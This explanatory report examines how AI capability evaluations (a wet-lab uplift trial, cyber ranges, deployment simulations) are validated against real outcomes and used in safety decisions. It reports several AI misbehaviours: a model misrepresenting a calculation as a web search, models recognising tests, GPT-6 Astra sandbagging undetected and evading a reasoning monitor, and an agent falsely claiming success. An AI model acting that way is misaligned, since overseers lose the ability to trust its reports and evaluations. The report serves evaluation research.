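Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The first rate is 0.79 times the second (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with language models reducing the completion rate by about three quarters or increasing it to about 2.6 times the internet-only rate.

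So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the results from all five of the trial's tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with models. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes 1, which would mean no effect. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

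The trial is much better evidence against a very large benefit. In the written tests, models raised novices' accuracy by a factor of about 3.4. If they had raised completion of the laboratory work by the same factor, about 17 of the 77 people would have finished, but only four did. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, similarly concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives some confidence there was no large effect.

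### Further along, but no more likely to finish

The language models looked more helpful when partial progress was measured. Hong and colleagues divided the laboratory work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the group with language models than in the group without. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA, which participants had to complete to succeed on the main outcome.

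Being ahead on 21 of 22 steps would be stronger evidence if the steps were independent. A person who gets far into a task counts as a success at every step up to that point, so a few persistent people can put their group ahead on many steps at once. Still, an evaluator who had measured only these steps would have reported a fairly consistent benefit and might have expected more people to finish.

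Transcripts from the DNA task suggest one reason proxy tests didn't match complete tasks. The models often recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. A test that scored only the speed of the first request would have counted the models as helpful despite their wrong advice.

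The trial also didn't cover a complete dangerous project. For safety, the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate, so participants never had to combine the results. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. These omissions made the trial easier than a real project. Other conditions may have made it harder, since participants had only eight weeks, couldn't study outside the sessions and couldn't ask anyone for help.

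### How far off were the forecasts?

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Using an approach much like the milestone method, they estimated the success rate on each core task and combined the estimates. They adjusted the result because people who succeed at growing cells are more likely to succeed at producing the virus. Simply multiplying the estimates would have given about 13% and 31%.

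The combined estimates were far too high because some of the success rates assumed for individual tasks were wrong. The researchers assumed that 53% of people would succeed at growing cells with the internet alone, and 55.3% did, but far fewer people than expected succeeded at the other two tasks. Even a correct formula for combining subtask success rates gives unreliable estimates if nobody has measured those rates.

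Outside experts made similar errors. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for forecasts before the results were available. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

| Forecast of completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
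|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial's planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Of the three groups surveyed, the virologists were the least accurate about both completion rates. But the ratio between their two forecasts was the smallest in the table, and it happens to match the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated from the pooled data. The virologists may have overestimated novices in general more than they overestimated the models, although 17 virologists are too few to be sure.

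### Why would good answers help so little?

Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests and the laboratory work measure different things. Experts write the test questions in technical language. Even if a model answers those questions correctly, a beginner may not know what to ask it or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

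The other possibility is that the participants used the models badly. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. If this is the main explanation, the trial underestimates what more skilled users could do. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation.

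Zhang and colleagues also found signs that novices used the models poorly. On most of their tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices with access to models. But while a model can completely replace the novice on a written test by supplying the answer, the novice still has to do the work in a laboratory.

### What the trial implies for newer models

The trial shows that models can do very well on written tests without greatly increasing the number of novices who finish the laboratory work. It doesn't show whether that remains true as scores rise. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 41.1%, while every model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with an expert reference of 31%.

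The 2025 result doesn't show whether written tests measure the danger from current models, because it is compatible with two explanations of what mainly held participants back. If it was their lack of manual skill, a model that scores 60% might leave the completion rate at about 5%, but if it was wrong advice that newer models no longer give, the rate might now be 25%.

Models have also changed in ways that scores on written tests may not reflect. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some biological design work themselves, whereas earlier models mainly explained to a person how to do it. That might remove some of a novice's difficulties, but the novice would still need laboratory skills.

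Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected the completion rate with models to be 7% in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts deserve some caution because the same group's median forecast for 2025 was about five times too high, and they may have overcorrected.

Such trials are slow. This one took a team of four more than a year, during which AI companies released four new leading models. Money is less of an obstacle, since METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions.

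### From hacking puzzles to a whole network

Cyberattacks are easier to simulate, because an agent can use much the same software to attack a simulated network as a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on single challenges, where they must find and exploit a weakness in one system, and on larger simulated networks called cyber ranges.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so an agent gets credit for partial progress. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos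 Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Attempts finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | Not stated |

Agents succeeded more often on single challenges than on the range. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges but finished the range 30% of the time. In the May results, it succeeded on every attempt at the six longest single challenges, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of those six but finished the range in three of ten attempts. Agents had up to 40 times as many tokens for the range as for the six challenges, so a smaller token budget can't explain their lower success rate on the range.

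The completion rates are rough because each comes from ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%, so the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview on this range could be luck. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement, because the April version couldn't finish it and the newer version finished it in three of ten attempts.

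### Half the steps is not half the risk

Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, half the total, and never finished. An agent that completed every step in half its attempts and none in the rest would have the same average, so the average alone doesn't show whether an agent ever finished.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at its first failure, an agent that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its attempts, and one that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46%. The observed rates were lower, at 0% and 30%. A few especially hard steps would produce this pattern, because most attempts would stop at the same places. But with ten attempts per model, the differences could also be chance.

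The April result for Mythos Preview suggests that attempts either finished or stopped well short. Its ten attempts averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Three completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average for Opus 4.6.

A hard early step can also hide how well an agent would do on later ones. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, since it never reached that part of the test.

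Partial progress was a more useful warning than the completion rate. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts, which still left a 95% upper bound of 26% on its completion rate. But it completed an average of 16 steps, which was much of the attack. A model that failed at the first step in all ten attempts would have had the same observed completion rate.

### What the simulated network leaves out

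Even a complete attack on one of these ranges is easier than an attack on a well-run company. The networks are small and weakly protected. The agent starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody is watching for intruders or trying to stop them, common defensive software is missing, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

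The absence of defenders matters even more when an attacker can try repeatedly. At a 30% success rate, an agent with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. But a real company might notice the first failed attempt and fix the weakness the agent used, which would lower its chances on the next. The simulated rate does not measure how quickly that would happen.

Other conditions could make the test rate too low. Performance was still improving at the range's limit of 100 million tokens, and an attacker might have better software or step in when the agent got stuck. The lack of defenses has the opposite effect, and no published result shows which effect is larger. AISI plans to add active defenses to its ranges, which would let it measure part of the difference.

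AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, which shows that some of these abilities transfer beyond simulations. Their success rate is unknown because nobody counted the attempts.

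## How should an evaluation method be checked against real outcomes?

The comparisons so far show particular methods giving wrong estimates on particular tasks. To learn whether a method can be trusted on tasks nobody has tried, evaluators need a validation study, in which they use the method to estimate success rates for a set of tasks, then measure those rates directly and compare them with the estimates.

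Suppose the owner of the website with the faulty login is considering an automatic test that costs a few cents per repair. The owner wants to know whether the test predicts how many of an agent's repairs the engineers will keep.

### Designing the study

The owner first has to define the quantity the method estimates. It might be the share of complete attempts by this agent, with this scaffold and budget, whose results the engineers still use after a month. If the definition is vague, people can pick whichever outcome best fits the forecast. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model's own replies would break its content rules, and expected a lower rate in the live product because other safeguards would stop some of those replies. Checking the estimates against the replies users received would therefore measure a different quantity.

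Before anyone sees the outcomes, evaluators should write down the method's estimates and intervals, the scoring rule, and a simple forecast to compare against, such as last month's success rate. The method isn't worth using if it scores no better than the simple forecast.

A random sample of real tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the average success rate, as Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating More with Less*. They also tried picking tasks that a language model judged to be hard, which finds failures quickly but overstates the overall failure rate. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.2 Codex failed 53.0% of the tasks picked this way, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen ones.

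But a random sample may include hardly any tasks on which the agent rarely succeeds, and a method can be accurate for common successes and wrong for rare ones. The evaluators should add more hard tasks and give them less weight in the averages. They shouldn't use the estimates under test to choose these tasks. The lowest estimates are often low partly by luck, so the measured rates would tend to be higher than the estimates even if the method had no bias.

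Evaluators then run the agent from start to finish many times on the same tasks and judge each attempt by its outcome. In the ten-task experiment on the milestone method, most of the bias appeared only when the researchers graded by the final answer. Someone also has to read a sample of transcripts, because a faulty outcome grader could make an accurate method look wrong.

Finally, the evaluators report the method's bias, interval coverage, and Brier score next to the rival's. These results should account for noise in the full runs. If the true success rate is 30%, the rate observed in 100 full runs will typically differ from it by 4.6 percentage points, even if the method's estimate is exactly right. Evaluators can correct for this on average by subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1) from each squared difference between the estimate and the observed rate, where p̂ is the observed rate and N is the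 number of runs.

Checking coverage requires many tasks as well as many runs. Suppose only 80% of a method's supposed 95% intervals contain the task's true success rate. The chance that at least 90% of the intervals in a study contain the true rate is still 38% with ten tasks, but less than 1% with 100 tasks.

### How many full runs are enough?

The table shows roughly how many full runs of one task are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a factor-of-two error in the method's estimate, using a standard two-sided test at the 5% level.

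| True success rate | Method's estimate | Full runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 50 |
| 30% | 60% | 20 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,300 |

The lower an agent's true success rate, the more runs it takes to show that an estimate is wrong. If the true rate is 1% and the estimate is 0.5%, 2,000 runs would produce about 20 successes instead of the predicted 10, and a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. In 100 runs, the expected difference would be only half a success, which is too small to distinguish from luck. The ten-task experiment had 100 full runs per task, which is plenty for a task with a 30% success rate but about a twentieth of what a 1% task can require. At a true rate of 0.01%, detecting an estimate that is half the true rate would take about 200,000 runs.

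The cost depends on the task. Asgari and colleagues estimate that running GPT 5.2 Codex on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs $225, or 45 cents per task. At that price, 2,000 attempts at a task would cost $900. For a simulated network attack that uses 100 million tokens per attempt, 2,000 attempts would use 200 billion.

Evaluators can spread the runs over several tasks if the method makes the same relative error on all of them. Ten tasks with true success rates of 1% and 200 runs each would again produce about 20 successes, while the estimates would predict 10. That difference is enough to detect a shared bias, but it doesn't measure the error on any one task, and errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

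The table also treats the method's estimate as fixed, but an estimate based on ten runs per milestone would vary if repeated. Evaluators should repeat the estimate as well as the full runs so that they can tell a biased method from an unlucky result.

### Correcting a cheap test with a few real outcomes

If real outcomes are expensive, evaluators can collect a small number and use them to correct a large set of proxy results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general way to do this. For an average, it amounts to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used:

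corrected rate = proxy rate in large sample − (proxy rate in small sample − true rate in small sample)

Suppose an agent attempts one repair for each of 1,000 faults, and 62% of the repairs pass the website owner's automatic test. On another 100 faults, 60% of the repairs pass, but the engineers keep only 36% of all the repairs. The test therefore overstates the success rate by 24 percentage points in the small sample, and the corrected rate for the large sample is 62% − 24% = 38%.

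The uncertainty in this figure comes from the 100 repairs and the 1,000 test results. If every repair that the engineers keep also passes the test, the test is wrong on 24 of the 100 repairs. For each repair, the variance of that error is 0.24 × 0.76, or 0.182, and dividing by 100 gives 0.00182. The 1,000 test results add 0.62 × 0.38/1,000, or 0.00024. The square root of the sum is 0.045, so the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points.

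The 100 real outcomes alone would give 36%, with a standard error of 4.8 points. Adding the 1,000 test results improves the precision only about as much as 12 more real outcomes would. Without correction, the test results would give 62%, which is far too high despite a standard error of only 1.5 points.

With a worse proxy, the correction can make the estimate less precise. If the test's verdicts were unrelated to which repairs the engineers kept, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the owner would do better to ignore the test. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving a poor proxy less weight.

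In this example, the best weight is about 0.55, so the estimate is 36% + 0.55 × (62% − 60%), or 37.1%. A simpler calculation gives the same answer. Across all 1,100 repairs, 61.8% pass the test, and the engineers keep 60% of the passing repairs they look at, so the estimate is 61.8% × 60%, or 37.1%. With this weight, the standard error falls to 3.9 points, so even this poor test reduces the error about as much as 50 extra outcomes would.

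*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many real outcomes a study needs. The table shows the same kind of calculation for this example, with 1,000 test results in every row except the first.

| What the owner uses | Standard error with 100 real outcomes | Real outcomes needed for a standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes only | 4.8 points | 256 |
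| Test that wrongly passes 24% of repairs, full weight | 4.5 points | 275 |
| The same test, best weight | 3.9 points | 175 |
| Test that wrongly passes 4% of repairs, full weight | 2.5 points | 59 |

The correction assumes that both samples come from the same mix of tasks. If the engineers look closely only at repairs that customers complained about, the small sample will make the test seem worse than it is. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the correction to some cases where the two samples differ. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the proxy must be independent of the data used to correct it. If the owner adjusts the test until it agrees with the engineers on those 100 repairs, the test will seem more accurate on the other 1,000 than it is, and the interval will be too narrow.

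A random sample of real outcomes is of little use when success is rare. If 200 of 10,000 repairs pass the test, a random sample of 100 would include about two of those passes. If the engineers are confident that the test never rejects a good repair, they can check just the 200 passes and count every true success. But if the test wrongly fails even 1% of good repairs, or can't recognize some unusual kind, this check will miss those repairs.

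### A forecast checked after release

The most thorough published check of a forecast against real use seems to be one OpenAI did on its own models. It concerns how often a model misbehaves rather than how often an agent succeeds, but it follows most of the steps above.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language-model grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. They used the share of replies with each kind of misbehavior as their forecast. After the new model's release, the same grader checked a sample of its real replies.

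OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

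Williams and colleagues also tested a simple forecast that each kind of misbehavior would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation scored better than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The published rates imply that the simulation's average would have been slightly better if only its forecast for calculator hacking had been perfect.

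In 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change. This is limited evidence for the simulation, because the comparison excludes the categories where a forecast of no change was nearly right. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change by that much.

Across 27 comparisons between successive models, the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common 20 times. An older kind of test, a collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so 16 times.

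The history of the forecasts shows why it helps to record everything. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected one mistake in each rival forecast, which made both rivals stronger and raised the p-value for the comparison with the older test from 0.006 to 0.047. They therefore say this result isn't confirmatory.

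They could also separate errors caused by the simulation from errors caused by changes in what users asked. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, any difference from its real rates, beyond sampling noise, had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two kinds of error sometimes went in opposite directions and partly cancelled.

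The study has important gaps. The same grader marked the simulated and the real replies, so any kind of misbehavior it always missed would not affect how closely the two matched. The conversations excluded business customers, coding agents and anything with an attached file. OpenAI says the method can't measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

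### Replaying an agent's work

The GPT-5.4 study simulated single replies, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and each depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on the live systems could cause the harm that evaluators are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools. It had a copy of the code from the time of the original job, the original record of the work, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

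To test how realistic the simulation was, another model tried to identify the real session in pairs of one real and one simulated session. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. Replaying GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 also produced rates of misbehavior similar to the real ones. These results are good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but they don't test a forecast for a new model.

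OpenAI has since used simulation for a much more capable agent, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking the flags from Astra's real work in the same way would show whether that ratio held.

A company could use the same design to forecast how often a new agent will succeed. It would replay last month's jobs with the agent, record the share of results its engineers accept, and compare this with the share they accept once the agent is in use. The engineers would have to judge both sets of work by the same rules, without knowing which jobs were simulated.

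### When a validation expires

A consistently biased method is still useful, because evaluators can correct for the bias. In the OpenAI data, only some errors were stable from one model to the next. The table shows two of the nine categories of forbidden content, picked with hindsight to illustrate the difference. Rates are cases per 100,000 replies.

| New model | Harassment: forecast | Harassment: observed | Sexual content: forecast | Sexual content: observed |
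|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 65.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 37.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

The observed rate of harassment was always a little less than twice the forecast. After two releases, an evaluator could have multiplied the third forecast by 1.87 and got 68.3, close to the observed 63.4. For sexual content, the first forecast was too high and the second was less than half the observed rate, so past results gave no reliable correction. Evaluators can't tell from one successful validation whether a method's errors are consistent, so they need to repeat the study on several models before they rely on a correction for the next.

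Users' requests also change. For a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their method's average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations.

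A test validated with one group of users may be less accurate for another. When Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated and real customers, the average gap across levels of difficulty was 13.0 points for young speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 points for young people in India. But the difference between the groups is uncertain. Each group had about 40 people doing four tasks each, and with samples that small, chance would produce a gap of roughly 5 points even if the simulation were perfect.

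A simulator trained to imitate customers can narrow the gap. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the corresponding gap was 18.8 points when GPT-5.5 played the customer and 6.9 points when a small model trained for the purpose did. But *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) found that simulators that imitate people more closely don't always produce success rates closer to those with real people, and it recommends comparing the success rates directly.

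A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from real use or from an evaluation. It labeled as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, including SWE-bench. A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily act differently in it, but if a new model behaves better in tests than in real use, the relationship between test results and real use found in older models will no longer hold, and the change won't show up in the test scores.

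Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but this check may become less reliable. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It was also able to underperform in evaluations without being caught when researchers instructed it to. Comparing replayed work with real work after release is a better check, since it doesn't depend on what the model writes about its motives.

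Between full validations, a company can watch for changes in how its agent behaves. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes comparing the current mix of a model's responses with an earlier mix. Suppose that at validation, an agent repaired the fault in 60% of attempts, admitted failure in 30%, and falsely claimed success in 10%. Six months later, the shares are 60%, 15% and 25%. The success rate hasn't changed, but the agent now admits fewer of its failures, so a test that relies on the agent's reports would give it a score of 85% instead of 70%.

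The company should make this comparison with the original mix as well as with last month's. A shift of two percentage points a month adds up to 24 points in a year, though each monthly change is easy to dismiss as noise. After a shift that large, the engineers would need to check a fresh sample of repairs.

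## What must be shown before an estimate informs a safety decision?

A developer could use the same estimate to declare an agent harmless, add safeguards, or let the agent work unsupervised, but each decision needs different evidence.

| Decision | What the evidence must show | Error that does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rule a danger out | The upper bound on the success rate is below the threshold | Estimate too high |
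| Take precautions | Nobody can yet show that the upper bound is below the threshold | Estimate too high |
| Trust the agent with work | The lower bound on the deployed success rate is above the rate the job needs | Estimate too low |

The first two decisions have different burdens of proof. Someone who rules out a danger has to show that the success rate is low, while taking precautions only requires showing that it might not be low.

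Suppose safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm if the model is above the threshold. They are worth the money if the chance of that exceeds 1/50, or 2%. A developer who puts the chance somewhere between 5% and 60% has a very imprecise estimate but doesn't need a better one to make this decision, because the whole range is above 2%.

Suppose each good login repair saves the website owner $50 and each bad one costs $200. The agent is worth using without review if more than 80% of its repairs are good. If the owner tries it on 100 real faults, the engineers must keep at least 87 of the repairs for the 95% lower bound on the success rate to reach 80%. If they keep 84, the agent may well be worth using without review, but the owner should continue to review its work.

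### Failing an easier test

Evaluators can sometimes rule out a dangerous ability by showing that an agent fails at an easier proxy task. If the agent can't succeed at the real task without succeeding at the proxy, its success rate on the real task can't be higher than its rate on the proxy. For example, suppose an agent has to find a website's password-checking code before it can break in, and it never finds the code in 300 runs. The 95% upper bound on its rate of finding the code is 1%, and the same bound applies to breaking in.

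An agent's failure to exploit one flaw doesn't show that it can't break into a program, because it may find another way in. OpenAI describes a case from ExploitBench, a benchmark where an agent receives a known flaw in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and tries to exploit it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, but it then recalled a different one from its training and used that to run its own code.

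To check whether agents can succeed without passing the proxy, evaluators can give several agents a harmless version of the real task and count how many of the successful ones fail the proxy. If a share s of successful agents fail it, the true success rate is at most the proxy rate divided by 1 − s. If all 30 successful agents pass the proxy, the 95% upper bound on s is 9.5%, which raises the 1% limit only to 1.1%.

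However, an agent that never passes the proxy can succeed only by another route, so a share measured on agents that are good at the proxy may not apply to it. Evaluators should therefore also test some agents that are bad at the proxy, to see whether any complete the harmless task anyway.

OpenAI uses this kind of argument for biology. In one test, Astra predicts how small changes to SHP2, a human protein, affect its function, after seeing measurements for about half of the changes. OpenAI considers this task more constrained than designing something new, so it believes a low score may indicate that a model has limited ability to help create new biological threats. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, Astra's best score was 0.40, below the preliminary threshold of 0.60.

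Passing the test may not be necessary for doing the real task, even though the test is plausibly easier. A model might predict changes to this protein badly and still help an expert in other ways, such as by running laboratory software or suggesting which experiments to try. OpenAI set the 0.60 threshold through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes no test of whether a model scoring below that could do the real task.

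A low score must also be shown to reflect a lack of ability, because Astra can underperform undetected when instructed to. On one set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors. There is no evidence that Astra deliberately underperformed in the biology tests, but a safety argument based entirely on failed tests is especially vulnerable to this possibility.

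### An upper bound of 0.3% and a threshold of 1%

Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards once an agent has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task in one full attempt. The milestone method gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.3%, so the agent appears to be well below the threshold. But in the ten-task experiment described earlier, the method gave the same upper bound for the task agent_script, which the tested agent completed in 3% of full runs.

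If the new bound is too low by the same factor of ten, the agent's true rate is 3%, three times the threshold. An error of 3.3 times would put it at the 1% threshold. The factor of ten is uncertain because it is based on three successes in 100 runs. The true rate for agent_script could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so its bound could have been too low by a factor of 2 to 28. If the new bound is too low by a factor of 2, the new agent is still below the threshold.

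The agent_script result is less unusual than it looks. The method's other errors look much smaller partly because success rates can't exceed 100%, so a bound of 48% can't be ten times too low. Odds, the number of successes per failure, give a fairer comparison. The odds at 1% are 3.4 times the odds at 0.3%. On four of the ten tasks, the observed odds were more than 3.4 times the odds at the upper bound.

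| Task | Upper bound | Observed rate | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| food_sales | 84.4% | 95% | 3.5 |
| scavenger_hunt | 47.7% | 79% | 4.1 |
| freon_volume | 64.9% | 91% | 5.5 |
| agent_script | 0.3% | 3% | 10.3 |

Errors large enough to hide a crossed threshold occurred on more than one task, though the ratio for food_sales is barely large enough to count. Nobody knows whether errors in the estimated odds of common successes carry over to rare ones.

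The company can't conclude that its agent is above 1% either, so the question remains open. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a valid evaluator, who may return "unresolved" even when an agent is safe but must rarely certify an unsafe one.

The same bias makes the milestone method more useful for triggering precautions. Its estimates tend to be too low, so if it gave a lower bound above 1%, the company would have a strong reason to act. (The exception is a test that starts the agent from human-written solutions, which can make the estimate too high.)

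### How large a margin, or how many more runs?

The company could add a safety margin and treat the agent as below the threshold only if the upper bound is 0.1% or less, a tenth of the threshold, which would rule out the 0.3% bound. If the company instead based the margin on the largest plausible error on agent_script, a factor of 28, the bound would have to be below about 0.035%.

Past errors can partly justify a margin. If the new task resembles n earlier validation tasks, the chance that the method's error on it is larger than every earlier error is at most 1/(n + 1). With ten earlier tasks this limit is about 9%, and lowering it to 1% takes 99 tasks. The calculation assumes that full runs measured the earlier errors exactly and that the new task could just as well have been one of the earlier ones. The second assumption is doubtful here because nearly all the earlier tasks were much easier.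 A tenfold margin is therefore an educated guess based on one bad case.

With a large margin, an agent with a true rate of 0.2% would almost never pass, so the company would often pay for safeguards that its own policy doesn't require.

More full runs would reduce the need for a margin, because they measure the test success rate without milestones. Each of the three plans in the table clears an agent whose true success rate is 1% at most 5% of the time.

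| Full runs | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing an agent at 0.1% | At 0.3% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 41% | 0.01% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 71% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,049 | 5 | Over 99% | 90% | Under 0.01% |

The smallest plan is enough to catch an agent like the one in agent_script if its true rate is 3%. But if the true rate is 0.3%, the company will see at least one success more than half the time and still won't be able to clear the agent. The largest plan would usually be enough to decide whether to clear it.

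The company has to choose a plan before it starts. Suppose it makes 299 runs, sees one success, and decides to continue to 473 runs, a plan that would allow one success if chosen in advance. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its chance of being cleared from 5% to about 7.6%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues likewise warn that, for their certificates, the combined procedure needs its own calibration if evaluators choose the number of tests or the pass rule after seeing results.

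Full runs don't test whether the agent would succeed at the same rate once deployed. If the company thinks that better-equipped users could triple the agent's success rate, the test has to show a rate below 0.33% to keep the deployed rate below 1%. That takes about 900 straight failures instead of 299. The factor of three needs separate evidence, such as a second team's attempt to improve the agent. If the policy limits the chance of success across repeated attempts, the threshold for each attempt must be lower.

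### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability does not specify a success rate. A model reaches the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It based this judgment on a few days of preliminary evaluations and expert opinion. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. These were precautions in the sense of the first table, and OpenAI took them without claiming to know how often Astra would succeed.

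In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI went further and concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The stronger evidence came from complete attacks on real software in a laboratory. According to OpenAI, experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results but could not give it ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

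For a threshold about what a model can do, one success under the right conditions is stronger evidence than any benchmark score. Astra's successes against two targets in OpenAI's tests don't give a success rate, and two is not obviously "many". In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. The difference may come from elicitation, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. A developer with only Irregular's results might have concluded that Astra was below the threshold.

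OpenAI uses written tests to decide whether a model has reached its High level in biology, meaning that the model might meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Models often refuse such questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

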